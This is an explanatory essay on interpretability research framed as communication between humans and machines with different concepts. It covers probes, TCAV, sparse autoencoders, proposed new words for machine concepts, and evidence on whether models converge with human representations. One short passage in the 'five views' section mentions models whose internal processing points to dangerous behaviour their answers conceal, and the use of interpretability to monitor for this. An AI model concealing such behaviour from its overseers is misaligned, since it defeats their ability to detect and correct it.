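# Interpretability as communication between humans and machines with different concepts

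## How concepts are found inside a model, and why the search came to be called communication

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a trained model produces the outputs it does. It is needed because developers design a neural network's training process and supply the data, but the network's abilities emerge from a very large number of small numerical adjustments that no person chose. Developers can therefore build a system that plays chess better than any human without being able to explain how it does so.

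Much interpretability research looks inside models for things people already recognise, such as truth, sentiment, or the safety of the king in chess. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and several of her colleagues argue that this misses much of what models contain. They think models have concepts that people have no words for and lack some that people have, so understanding a model is a problem of communication. Other researchers think that this gap will close by itself, that ordinary language can already bridge it, or that interpretability should aim at something other than communication.

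### Concepts as directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called the token embedding. These numbers go through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them and passes the result to the next. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is called the activation at that layer. Image models work in much the same way but start from pixels.

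An activation in a large model has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to one clear concept. Researchers who studied individual neurons found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Researchers therefore began looking for concepts in directions. They treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and their working assumption is that moving in a given direction means "more of this concept". In a classic example from word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggests a direction for gender.

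The evidence for this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Even the success of the analogy arithmetic depends on the test. One popular set of word embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogies but below 30% on a larger one. Still, directions work well enough for enough concepts that most of the tools below rely on them.

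The simplest of these tools is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose an image model has a layer with only three numbers, and someone wants to know whether that layer registers stripes. Two striped photographs produce the activations (4, 0, 3) and (6, 2, 3), which average (5, 1, 3). Two plain ones produce (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, −1), which average (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0, 3). This is a concept vector for "striped", a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. (There are several recipes for computing one; Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, include this difference of averages among the typical choices.) Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives the unit direction d = (0.8, 0, 0.6). To read the concept from a new activation h, multiply entry by entry and add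 up:

score = h · d = 0.8h₁ + 0h₂ + 0.6h₃

The striped average scores 5.8 and the plain average 0.8, so the halfway point, 3.3, can serve as the cut-off. A new photograph with activation (4, 7, 2) scores 3.2 + 0 + 1.2 = 4.4, so the probe classifies it as striped. Another with activation (2, 9, 1) scores 2.2 and is classified as plain. The 9 doesn't affect the score because this direction gives the middle number zero weight.

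Steering uses the same direction to change a model's behaviour, by altering its activations or inputs. Adding 2d to the plain photograph's activation turns (2, 9, 1) into (3.6, 9, 2.2), which scores 4.2, so the later layers receive an activation that counts as striped. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened the feature, the model wrote more about the bridge.

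A probe's results depend heavily on which distinction researchers train it to detect. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones in its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate, but the same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces. The model tracked the board relative to the player whose turn it was. The researchers could discover this because "mine" and "yours" are human ideas too. If the model had sorted the pieces in a way nobody thought to test, they would have seen only the low accuracy.

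### Testing for concepts that people chose

A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* partly to answer that question. The usual explanation for an image classifier's decision at the time was a saliency map, which scores every pixel for its importance. Kim's group objected that people think in concepts, not pixels. They already treated interpretation as translation between two spaces, defining it as a function from E_m, the vector space of the model's internal state, to E_h, the vector space of human concepts.

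TCAV works as follows. A user collects pictures that show a concept, say stripes, along with a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector v. Then, for every zebra photograph x, the method computes how the model's "zebra" score would change if the activation moved a tiny step along v:

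S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation, and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a zebra score. The gradient, ∇h, measures how strongly the score responds to each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If the step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. Since any set of pictures yields some vector, the group typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

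Most of the results were as hoped. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", an unintended bias. A medical case bears more on later work. In a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a high score for mild cases, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the group said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV had no way to pass on her correction.

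Some of TCAV's faults are statistical. Schnoor and colleagues show that because the score counts only whether each S is positive, the result for a borderline concept can stay nearly random however many examples the user collects. They propose a graded count instead. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes another weakness, which TCAV shares with probes, that a concept's score includes the contribution of other concepts that tend to occur with it.

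TCAV also has a limit that better statistics will not remove, because a person has to supply the example pictures. To gather examples of stripes, a person must already be able to pick stripes out, and will nearly always have a word for them. If a model relies on a pattern that no one has noticed, no one will collect examples of it, and TCAV will not test for it. This was no drawback for the doctors. In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim said that experts tend to arrive with a list of concepts they care about and want to test. When the interviewer asked what happens if people do not know what to ask, she mentioned work on discovering concepts automatically, but she called conversation between humans and machines "the crux of interpretability".

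### Starting from the model

Some methods do not need a list of human concepts to start with. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, each representing a feature, and is trained to use only a few at a time. The dictionary can hold more directions than the activations have dimensions, which matters because models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions.

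A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody has named. A person or another model then has to describe each one in human vocabulary, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it. The autoencoder also loses information when it reconstructs the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

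Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that cause it. Chris Olah, who led early work in the field at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, coined the term. The research is usually compared to reverse engineering a finished program into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some components search for an earlier "A", others attend to whatever came after it, and together they account for the prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that many people now use the term for any research on a model's internals. Researchers using TCAV start with a concept and look for something in the network that matches it, whereas those who reverse engineer a network start with its parts and try to work out what each one does.

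### Two overlapping circles

By the early 2020s Kim had lost faith in many of her field's tools, including some of her own. She and her colleagues had found that saliency maps from a trained network looked almost the same as maps from a network with randomised weights, so the maps could hardly be explaining what the network had learned. In her 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, she blamed the habit of pretending that machines think in human concepts.

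She drew the alternative as two overlapping circles. H is what humans know or can represent, and M is what a machine does. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both share, and stripes are a fair example. H−M is what only humans have. Kim places there the human values that a machine has no vocabulary for, and she explains the difficulty with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection weaker than love and stronger than liking, never romantic, which grows only with time. To explain it to a foreigner she would have to explain a good deal about Korean culture as well. A network that has only ever sorted photographs of animals has nothing that corresponds to *jeong*. (A large language model can define the word, though that alone does not settle whether it has the concept.)

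M−H is the set of concepts that only the machine has, and the standard example comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

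Move 37 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The same page gives the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so an improbable move need not come from an alien concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which looks for new chess ideas in AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, lists three possible sources of superhuman play, namely sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and the move may have come largely from the search. Kim claims only that players can perhaps account for the move in hindsight, over pages of analysis, but do not know how to generalise it. If there is a general idea behind the move, it belongs in M−H, but the move alone does not show that there is one.

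### The 2022 keynote

Kim turned the diagram into a research programme in *Beyond interpretability*, her 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. She argued that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects, both on their own and together with people, as well as building tools that generate explanations. The long-term goal was a language through which people could learn from machines. She expected it to be imperfect, like every language, but still useful.

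The scientific half of the programme borrows from the study of living things. In a later essay, *Google Brain researcher Been Kim envisions a scientific approach to interpretability*, Kim compares models to aliens and recommends observing them, running controlled experiments on them and examining their internals. People see a whole triangle when a picture shows only its corners. In an experiment described in the keynote, Kim and her colleagues found that neural networks also fill in the triangle, but only after they have been trained to generalise.

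She was less definite about the language. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim thought it would probably resemble no human language and that different kinds of task would need different languages. It should reflect the nature of the machines and expand what people know, so that the two circles overlap more. To support the idea that an imperfect language can be useful, she described a cooking game in which players received advice from a machine, some of it wrong. Advice tied to a goal ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce") still helped them, while errors reduced the usefulness of bare instructions more. This is encouraging, but the advice was in plain English and about familiar things, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts from M−H.

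The word "communication" fits this programme because a conversation needs a shared vocabulary, as Kim (2023) said in *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a lecture at Stanford University. A probe can detect only the concepts someone chose to look for, and it gives people no way to respond to the model, which the retinopathy doctor wanted to do.

### Five views of the goal

Researchers who use these tools disagree about what they are for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) see the goal as a shared vocabulary, with new words for concepts that only one side has. They also describe several opposing views in order to rebut them. One is that machine and human concepts will converge as models get larger, so interpretability only has to deal with a temporary gap. Another is that existing language is enough, so the task is translation, and researchers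 need methods that turn any machine concept into an ordinary description, even a long one.

On the reverse-engineering view, the goal is an exact account of the model's mechanism, whether or not it resembles anything people would say to each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared this aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. On the remaining view, the goal is only to detect deception, where a model's internal processing points to dangerous behaviour that its answers conceal. The two camps share many methods and people, and Sharkey and colleagues include monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the aims of mechanistic interpretability. But someone who wants only a warning could be satisfied with a single reliable probe, without understanding the rest of the model.

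## The case for building a shared vocabulary

In a position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue for a direction of research and support it with a few small experiments. The strongest form of their argument has five premises.

1. Humans and machines form different concepts, even where they seem to share one.
2. To understand a model, people must be able to refer to its concepts. To control it, they must get their own concepts across to it.
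3. Existing words do this badly. Some machine concepts have no word at all, and for others the nearest word suggests a closer match than there is.
4. An exact record of a model's computation is too detailed to help, and general remarks about its behaviour are too vague.
5. A new word that both sides learn to use can avoid these problems. It is short and reusable, it combines with other words, and it does not bring an old meaning along.

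They conclude that researchers should develop neologisms, or new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that communication without new words will be slow and easy to get wrong. Their paper's title goes further and says that people can't understand AI with the words they have. They don't quite defend that, since they concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary words, though the description might be long and clumsy.

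### The assumption that concepts differ

Hewitt and colleagues openly assume the first premise without trying to prove it. They use "concept" broadly, to cover ways of grouping things, evaluating them or carrying out a skill. In their view, a model's notions of sentiment, good code and what a text is about all differ from a person's. They expect even the concepts in the overlap, M∩H, to differ on close inspection.

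There is reason to expect models to have different concepts from people, because they learn differently. A later blog post about the research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, traces a model's concepts to trillions of tokens of text, several kinds of reward during training, and quirks of the model's architecture. But people wrote most of that text, and learning differently does not guarantee that models will form different concepts.

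The premise that humans and machines have different concepts is easy to satisfy if small differences count. Two teachers who give the same essay different marks have somewhat different concepts of a good essay, but they don't need a new word to discuss it. The case for a new vocabulary therefore needs differences large enough to cause real misunderstandings. But the differences can't be that large everywhere, because people can only teach a model a new word, or learn one from it, by using words that both already understand in similar ways.

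### Abstraction and confirmation bias

Researchers who accept that models have different concepts from ours must still decide how much detail to include when describing a model. Hewitt and colleagues call this the abstraction problem. At one extreme, anyone with a copy of a model can list every multiplication it performs for a given input. No description could be more accurate, but nobody regards such a list as understanding. At the other extreme, someone might say that "AlphaZero is willing to give up pieces for a better position". That is worth knowing, but a player can't learn from it which piece to give up, or when.

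Words involve the same choice. No language has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one person's table, because hardly anyone would use it. Very general words, such as "thing", convey little, and a language needs only a few of them. Most words are in between. Chess players, for example, use the word "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once. Forks occur with different pieces on different squares, so the word leaves out most of the position, but a player who hears it still knows what to look for.

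Hewitt and colleagues hope that new words for machine concepts will settle at a similar level of detail, because people stop using words that are too narrow or too vague. But chess players arrived at "fork" and "pin" over many games and conversations. A word that a research team defined last week has not gone through that process, so we can't assume it has the right level of detail.

The other problem Hewitt and colleagues name is confirmation bias. Researchers like to find human-like things in models, and the names they choose can make a match look closer than it is. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this label is not bad at first glance, but they prefer "sentiment_M", where the M marks the concept as the machine's. The M is a reminder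 that the concept overlaps with human sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways that nobody has worked out yet.

This worry is much older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the names suggest. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) gives "G0034" as an example of a more neutral label.

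### What a new word adds

The most obvious benefit is brevity. Dutch speakers can say "gezelligheid" for the warm, cosy and sociable feeling of an evening with friends, while English speakers have to describe it each time. They also have to describe *jeong*, Kim's Korean example. Once people have learned either word, they can use it in situations that weren't covered when they were taught it.

Words can also be combined. Suppose "good_M" stands for whatever a model treats as a good answer, and people find that it matches their own idea of a good answer except that it favors long ones. They could then ask for an answer that is good_M but short. Hewitt and colleagues emphasize this because there is no limit to what people may want to say about a model. A finite list of features can't cover all of it, but a language can, because people can build new sentences from old words.

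The same example shows how people can use a word to control a model. Researchers can already do this with steering, but steering usually means working with activations, which few users can do. Once a developer has added a word to a model, anyone who can write a prompt can use it. They can also negate the word or make it conditional ("make this good_M unless the reader is a child"), which is hard to do by adding a vector to an activation.

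None of this shows that the word means what people think it means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not ensure faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects what happens inside the model. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, for instance if the prompt above produces good short answers. This standard is practical and easy to check, but a word could meet it even if the people using it have little idea what the model's concept is.

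### Referring to a concept and understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues say that when concepts differ, people can neither refer to the new concepts concisely nor understand them, and that a new word solves only the problem of reference. Solving that problem can be valuable on its own. Doctors often name a syndrome long before they know its cause, and the name helps them collect cases and compare notes.

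Hewitt and colleagues add a condition for understanding, taken from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. His zone of proximal development is the range between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer. A good neologism should refer to something in that range, which people do not yet understand but could learn. This is why Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four of the world's strongest grandmasters, all winners of some world championship title, rather than to weaker players, who would have had more to learn.

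The condition makes it harder to say who shares the vocabulary. A world champion may be able to grasp an idea that is far too hard for a club player, so "human concepts" is not a single set. Whether something counts as an explanation also depends on the audience. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) describes a developer and a regulator who read the same plot of which inputs affected a model's decision and disagree about whether it explains anything. If a company's engineers learn a new word for something in their model, the public and its representatives still have to learn it separately.

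Some machine concepts may be impossible for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if a model relies on it but no translation into human terms could make it understandable. They argue that if models have many important concepts of this kind, interpretability research may be fundamentally flawed. They therefore propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time and suitable aids. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, and they leave the class of complexity for others to define.

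The vocabulary programme also needs something like the weak form. Without it, people could name an alien concept, and might even use the name to control a model, but they would not understand what the name meant.

Both sides also have to adopt a vocabulary before it is shared. *Private Etymology* (2026), which looks at private symbols that develop between a person and an AI system over a long period, makes this part of its definition. A symbol that the system invents and explains does not count as shared until there is evidence that both sides have taken up its meaning.

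### When two parties mean the same thing by a name

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person. It gives a formal account of when that person can safely attach the name of a familiar concept to something inside the machine.

They picture the person with a set of knobs, one for each of the person's own concepts. For pictures of simple objects, one knob might change the colour and another the shape. The person also has a display of the variables in the machine's representation. If turning the colour knob moves one variable in a way the person can follow, and the other knobs leave that variable alone, the person can call it "colour". The machine's representation is then aligned with the person's concepts. In symbols, each machine variable that is supposed to be interpretable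 must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hₖ, Nⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the machine variable, Hₖ is the one human concept it corresponds to, μⱼ is the rule that converts the concept into the variable, and Nⱼ is random noise. Each of the human concepts in question needs at least one machine variable of its own, and two conditions must hold:

- As long as Hₖ stays the same, Mⱼ does not change when the other human concepts change.
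- As Hₖ increases, the average value of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

The first condition rules out mixtures. Suppose, for illustration, that the sentiment neuron's activation were 0.8 times how positive a review is plus 0.2 times how long it is, with both on a scale from 0 to 10. A review that rates 9 for positivity and 1 for length would score 7.2 + 0.2 = 7.4. One that rates 7 for positivity and 10 for length would score 5.6 + 2 = 7.6. The less positive review would get the higher score, although the activation would look like a perfect measure of sentiment on reviews of similar length.

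The second condition rules out scrambling. A variable might depend only on temperature but have the value 7 at 10 degrees, 2 at 20 degrees and 9 at 30 degrees, so nobody could guess its value at 25 degrees. A variable that records the temperature in Fahrenheit meets the condition, even for someone who thinks in Celsius, because it always rises when the temperature does.

Checking a variable against labelled examples is not enough to establish either condition. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to encode the shape and size of white figures on a black background, with full labels for both. During training every figure was in the centre. The researchers then moved the figures towards the edges and tried to predict from the "shape" and "size" variables alone whether a figure was nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. They did better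 than chance, so the variables also carried information about position. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' advice to be suspicious of familiar names, even when the person who chose the name had good data.

The definition depends on the person's own concepts, even where those don't match the real causes of what the person sees. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with colour blindness. Certain wavelengths of light may help produce an image even though a colour-blind observer can't tell them apart. A model that encodes them separately may describe the scene accurately, but that observer has no way to vary one without the other, and so can't match the model's variables to anything familiar.

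Everyone is like the colour-blind observer when it comes to a concept in M−H. Nobody has a knob for it, so nobody can use the test to check whether they have understood it. Naming the concept does not change this. A person who cannot tell red from green can still learn both words and correctly say that tomatoes are red and grass is green. To share the concept with the model, people have to learn to tell apart cases that used to look the same to them.

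Marconato and colleagues also explain why a perfect match is rarely necessary. People communicate quite well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and only the concepts that appear in a conversation have to match. If a model explains whether apples are ripe, its "red" should match the user's, but its "blue" hardly matters. Whether researchers need a separate word for sentiment_M depends on their purpose. For sorting film reviews, "sentiment" may be close enough. Even with a perfect match, people can misread an explanation when they are confused or have too much to take in.

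### Teaching the person first

Ayonrinde puts more emphasis on the learner in the position paper *Position* (2025). He calls interpretability a bidirectional communication problem and argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to its recipient, and effectively communicated. He thinks mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness and paid too little attention to the other two. To address this, he proposes "concept enrichment", using the model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts. He analyses two approaches to this, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation.

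Ayonrinde agrees with Hewitt and colleagues that people need to learn new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues begin with a word and hope that understanding will follow as people use it, while Ayonrinde begins with instruction and treats a new word as optional. He also requires faithfulness, whereas they judge a word by whether it is useful. Although he describes communication in both directions, both of his approaches are for teaching people. Hewitt and colleagues also want words for teaching human concepts to machines, which matters more for control.

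Ayonrinde's order seems better for concepts in M−H, because a person who has already learned to recognise the cases knows what the word refers to. For human concepts that a model lacks, starting with the word makes more sense, since a developer can train the model on as many examples as necessary.

### Whether different concepts call for new words

People can pass on a concept without naming it. Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's ideas to the grandmasters with example positions. Machines can do this too. In OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching*, a "teacher" network picks examples to convey a concept to a "student" network. If the student learns the concept first and the teacher then learns to choose examples for it, the examples tend to make sense to people too. If the two networks train together, they can settle on a private code in which, say, pictures of llamas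 and motorcycles stand for "dog". The student gets the right answer, but a person would learn nothing about dogs from the pictures. A new word could likewise work well inside a model but teach people nothing about the concept it stands for.

Explaining a concept through examples can take a great many of them. Marconato and colleagues consider a person and a machine whose concepts are all yes-or-no and carry the same information in a different arrangement. With ten such concepts, matching the two arrangements could take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labelled examples. If the machine's variables already lined up one by one with the person's concepts, about ten would be enough. Once people have worked through a long set of examples, or a page of description, a word lets them refer back to it instead of repeating it each time the subject comes up.

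So a difference in concepts calls for new words only when people have to refer to the same unfamiliar concept repeatedly. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) says much the same about ordinary language, where people coin a word such as "doomscrolling" once there is enough demand for the concept. A paragraph of description is enough for a concept that comes up once in a safety report.

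New words also cause problems until everyone has learned them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites earlier research in which replacing a single word in a sentence with a recently invented word of nearly the same meaning reduced the quality of machine translation by almost half on average. The meaning barely changed, so most of the drop must have come from the word being unfamiliar.

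### Whether a label can mislead

A new label meant to prevent false confidence may not do so for long. "Sentiment_M" is easy to remember because it contains the word "sentiment", and for the same reason people may soon forget about the M. A label like McDermott's "G0034" will not mislead anyone, but few people could remember it or guess how to use it in a sentence. Any name that helps people recall what a concept is like will also bring back some of the old meaning.

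*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Ki, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn from being told what new slang means. The 234 participants, who spoke English as a second language, saw eight recent expressions, such as "delulu" and "crash out", in social media posts. Some participants got only the post. Others also got an AI model's definition, its rewrite of the post in simpler English, its explanation of how people use the expression, or a full dictionary page. Each participant then wrote messages to an imaginary friend using the new expressions, and native speakers rated the messages.

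Only the explanations of usage improved the messages on every measure. The dictionary pages helped on some, and neither the definitions nor the rewritten posts made a reliable difference. The rewritten posts did make people more confident, and people rated them more helpful than the definitions. In a separate task, participants judged whether an expression fitted a given message. Their ratings differed from those of native speakers by an average of 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, and no form of help reliably reduced this gap.

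The expression "reheat nachos" was a particular problem. It means to produce a weaker version of an earlier song or album, but the AI model defined it literally, as warming up nachos. After reading that definition, one participant wrote to the friend about a badly reheated pizza, and the native speakers rated the message between 1 and 1.5 out of 10. Some participants said they couldn't judge whether the help was correct when a term was entirely new to them.

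These were human words for fairly simple human ideas, so machine concepts should be harder to learn. The study suggests that someone introducing a new word should show people how to use it and then test them, because people are poor judges of whether they have understood it. Ki and colleagues could ask native speakers to mark the answers, but a machine concept has no human native speakers, so an examiner would have to compare each learner's use of the word with what the model does in cases the learner has not seen.

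## The view that human and machine concepts will converge with scale

People who hold what Hewitt and colleagues call the "automatic convergence" view expect larger models and more data to close the gap between human and machine concepts. If that were about to happen, building a shared vocabulary would be a waste of effort. Supporters of the view can point out that language models could barely produce a coherent paragraph a few years ago and now write poetry, code and emails, which would be hard to do without learning many human concepts.

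### Why different minds might find the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a theoretical reason to expect convergence. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. For example, to predict how a container of gas will affect its surroundings, an engineer needs to know its temperature, pressure and volume, but not where each molecule is. Wentworth also thinks these summaries are the objects and categories that people already have concepts for. Any mind that has to predict the same world would find them useful, so a wide range of minds should learn roughly the same ones.

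Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalize part of this. They ask when two agents that make the same predictions about an environment, but may explain them with different hidden variables, are guaranteed to be able to translate one agent's variables into the other's. Roughly, a variable translates if it accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common and an observer can work it out from any of several parts. For example, you can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any small sample, and once you know it, one sample gives you no further information about another. The result still holds when these conditions are only approximately met, but it doesn't establish how many human concepts meet them. Temperature probably does, but it is much less clear that *jeong* or the idea of a good essay does.

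Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a similar prediction about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and supported it with measurements. They proposed that networks trained for different purposes, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world. They expect scale to drive the convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, and larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, a tendency they think strengthens with size.

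In one of their examples, language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human colour vision does.

### How to compare two models

Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, since the first entry in one has nothing to do with the first entry in the other. They compare which inputs each model treats as similar. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Given a set of photographs with captions, they found each photograph's k nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's k nearest neighbours in a language model. The score for item i is the share of neighbours that appear in both sets:

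s(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours, and the overall score is the average over all items. Suppose there are five captioned photographs and k is 2. The vision model is influenced by colour, so it puts the yellow canary near the yellow fruit, while the language model mostly groups fruit with fruit.

| Item | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Score |
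|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | banana, canary | banana, kiwi fruit | 0.5 |
| Banana | lemon, canary | lemon, kiwi fruit | 0.5 |
| Kiwi fruit | lemon, banana | lemon, banana | 1 |
| Canary | lemon, sparrow | sparrow, banana | 0.5 |
| Sparrow | canary, kiwi fruit | canary, lemon | 0.5 |

The average is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two models with randomly chosen neighbours would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 on average. With the 1,024 captioned images and k of 10 that Huh and colleagues used, the chance level is about 0.01.

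Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text also overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. But the highest overlap score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a large difference that still needs explaining.

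### Whether models are becoming more alike

Similarity scores can rise with scale even when two models have nothing in common. This is a particular problem for global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs. Models with more dimensions get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best-scoring pair of layers, and models with more layers give them more pairs to choose from.

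In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and found the score τ that shuffled data would rarely exceed. They rescaled each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), counting anything below τ as zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on an overall layout, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

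Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that the nearest neighbour among only 1,024 images may not be close. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't fully explain the drop. The overlap between vision and language held steady when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Both kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

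Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models' similarity to vision models levelled off instead of rising with ability. When they used two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies use tests of different strictness. Two models can have the same nearest neighbours for every input and still disagree about the distances, so they would pass a less strict test and fail a stricter one. The Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, requires all the distances to match, but its main evidence came from one of the less strict tests. Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can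 remove a trend as a side effect of how it treats the best pair of layers. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly with each other on how their representations arrange sentences overall, but less on which sentences are closest to each other. In general, the evidence for convergence is best for broad structure. Convergence at that level would make a new word for "car" unnecessary, but finer distinctions might still need new words.

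### Comparing models with people

Models could become more similar to each other without becoming more like people, since models trained on similar data might all learn a concept that no person has. Huh and colleagues also point out that developers often try to make AI imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. So the convergence view needs evidence that compares models with people.

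There is some evidence for this view. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Better models more closely resembled both each other and the human visual cortex. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on cognitive science experiments, found a correlation of 0.81 between the size of open-weight models and how well they matched human behaviour on text tasks. The match tended to be worse for physical reasoning.

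*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models gave ratings closer to people's on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). These exceptions are a problem for the hope that scale will teach machines human values, since many of those values concern what living things feel.

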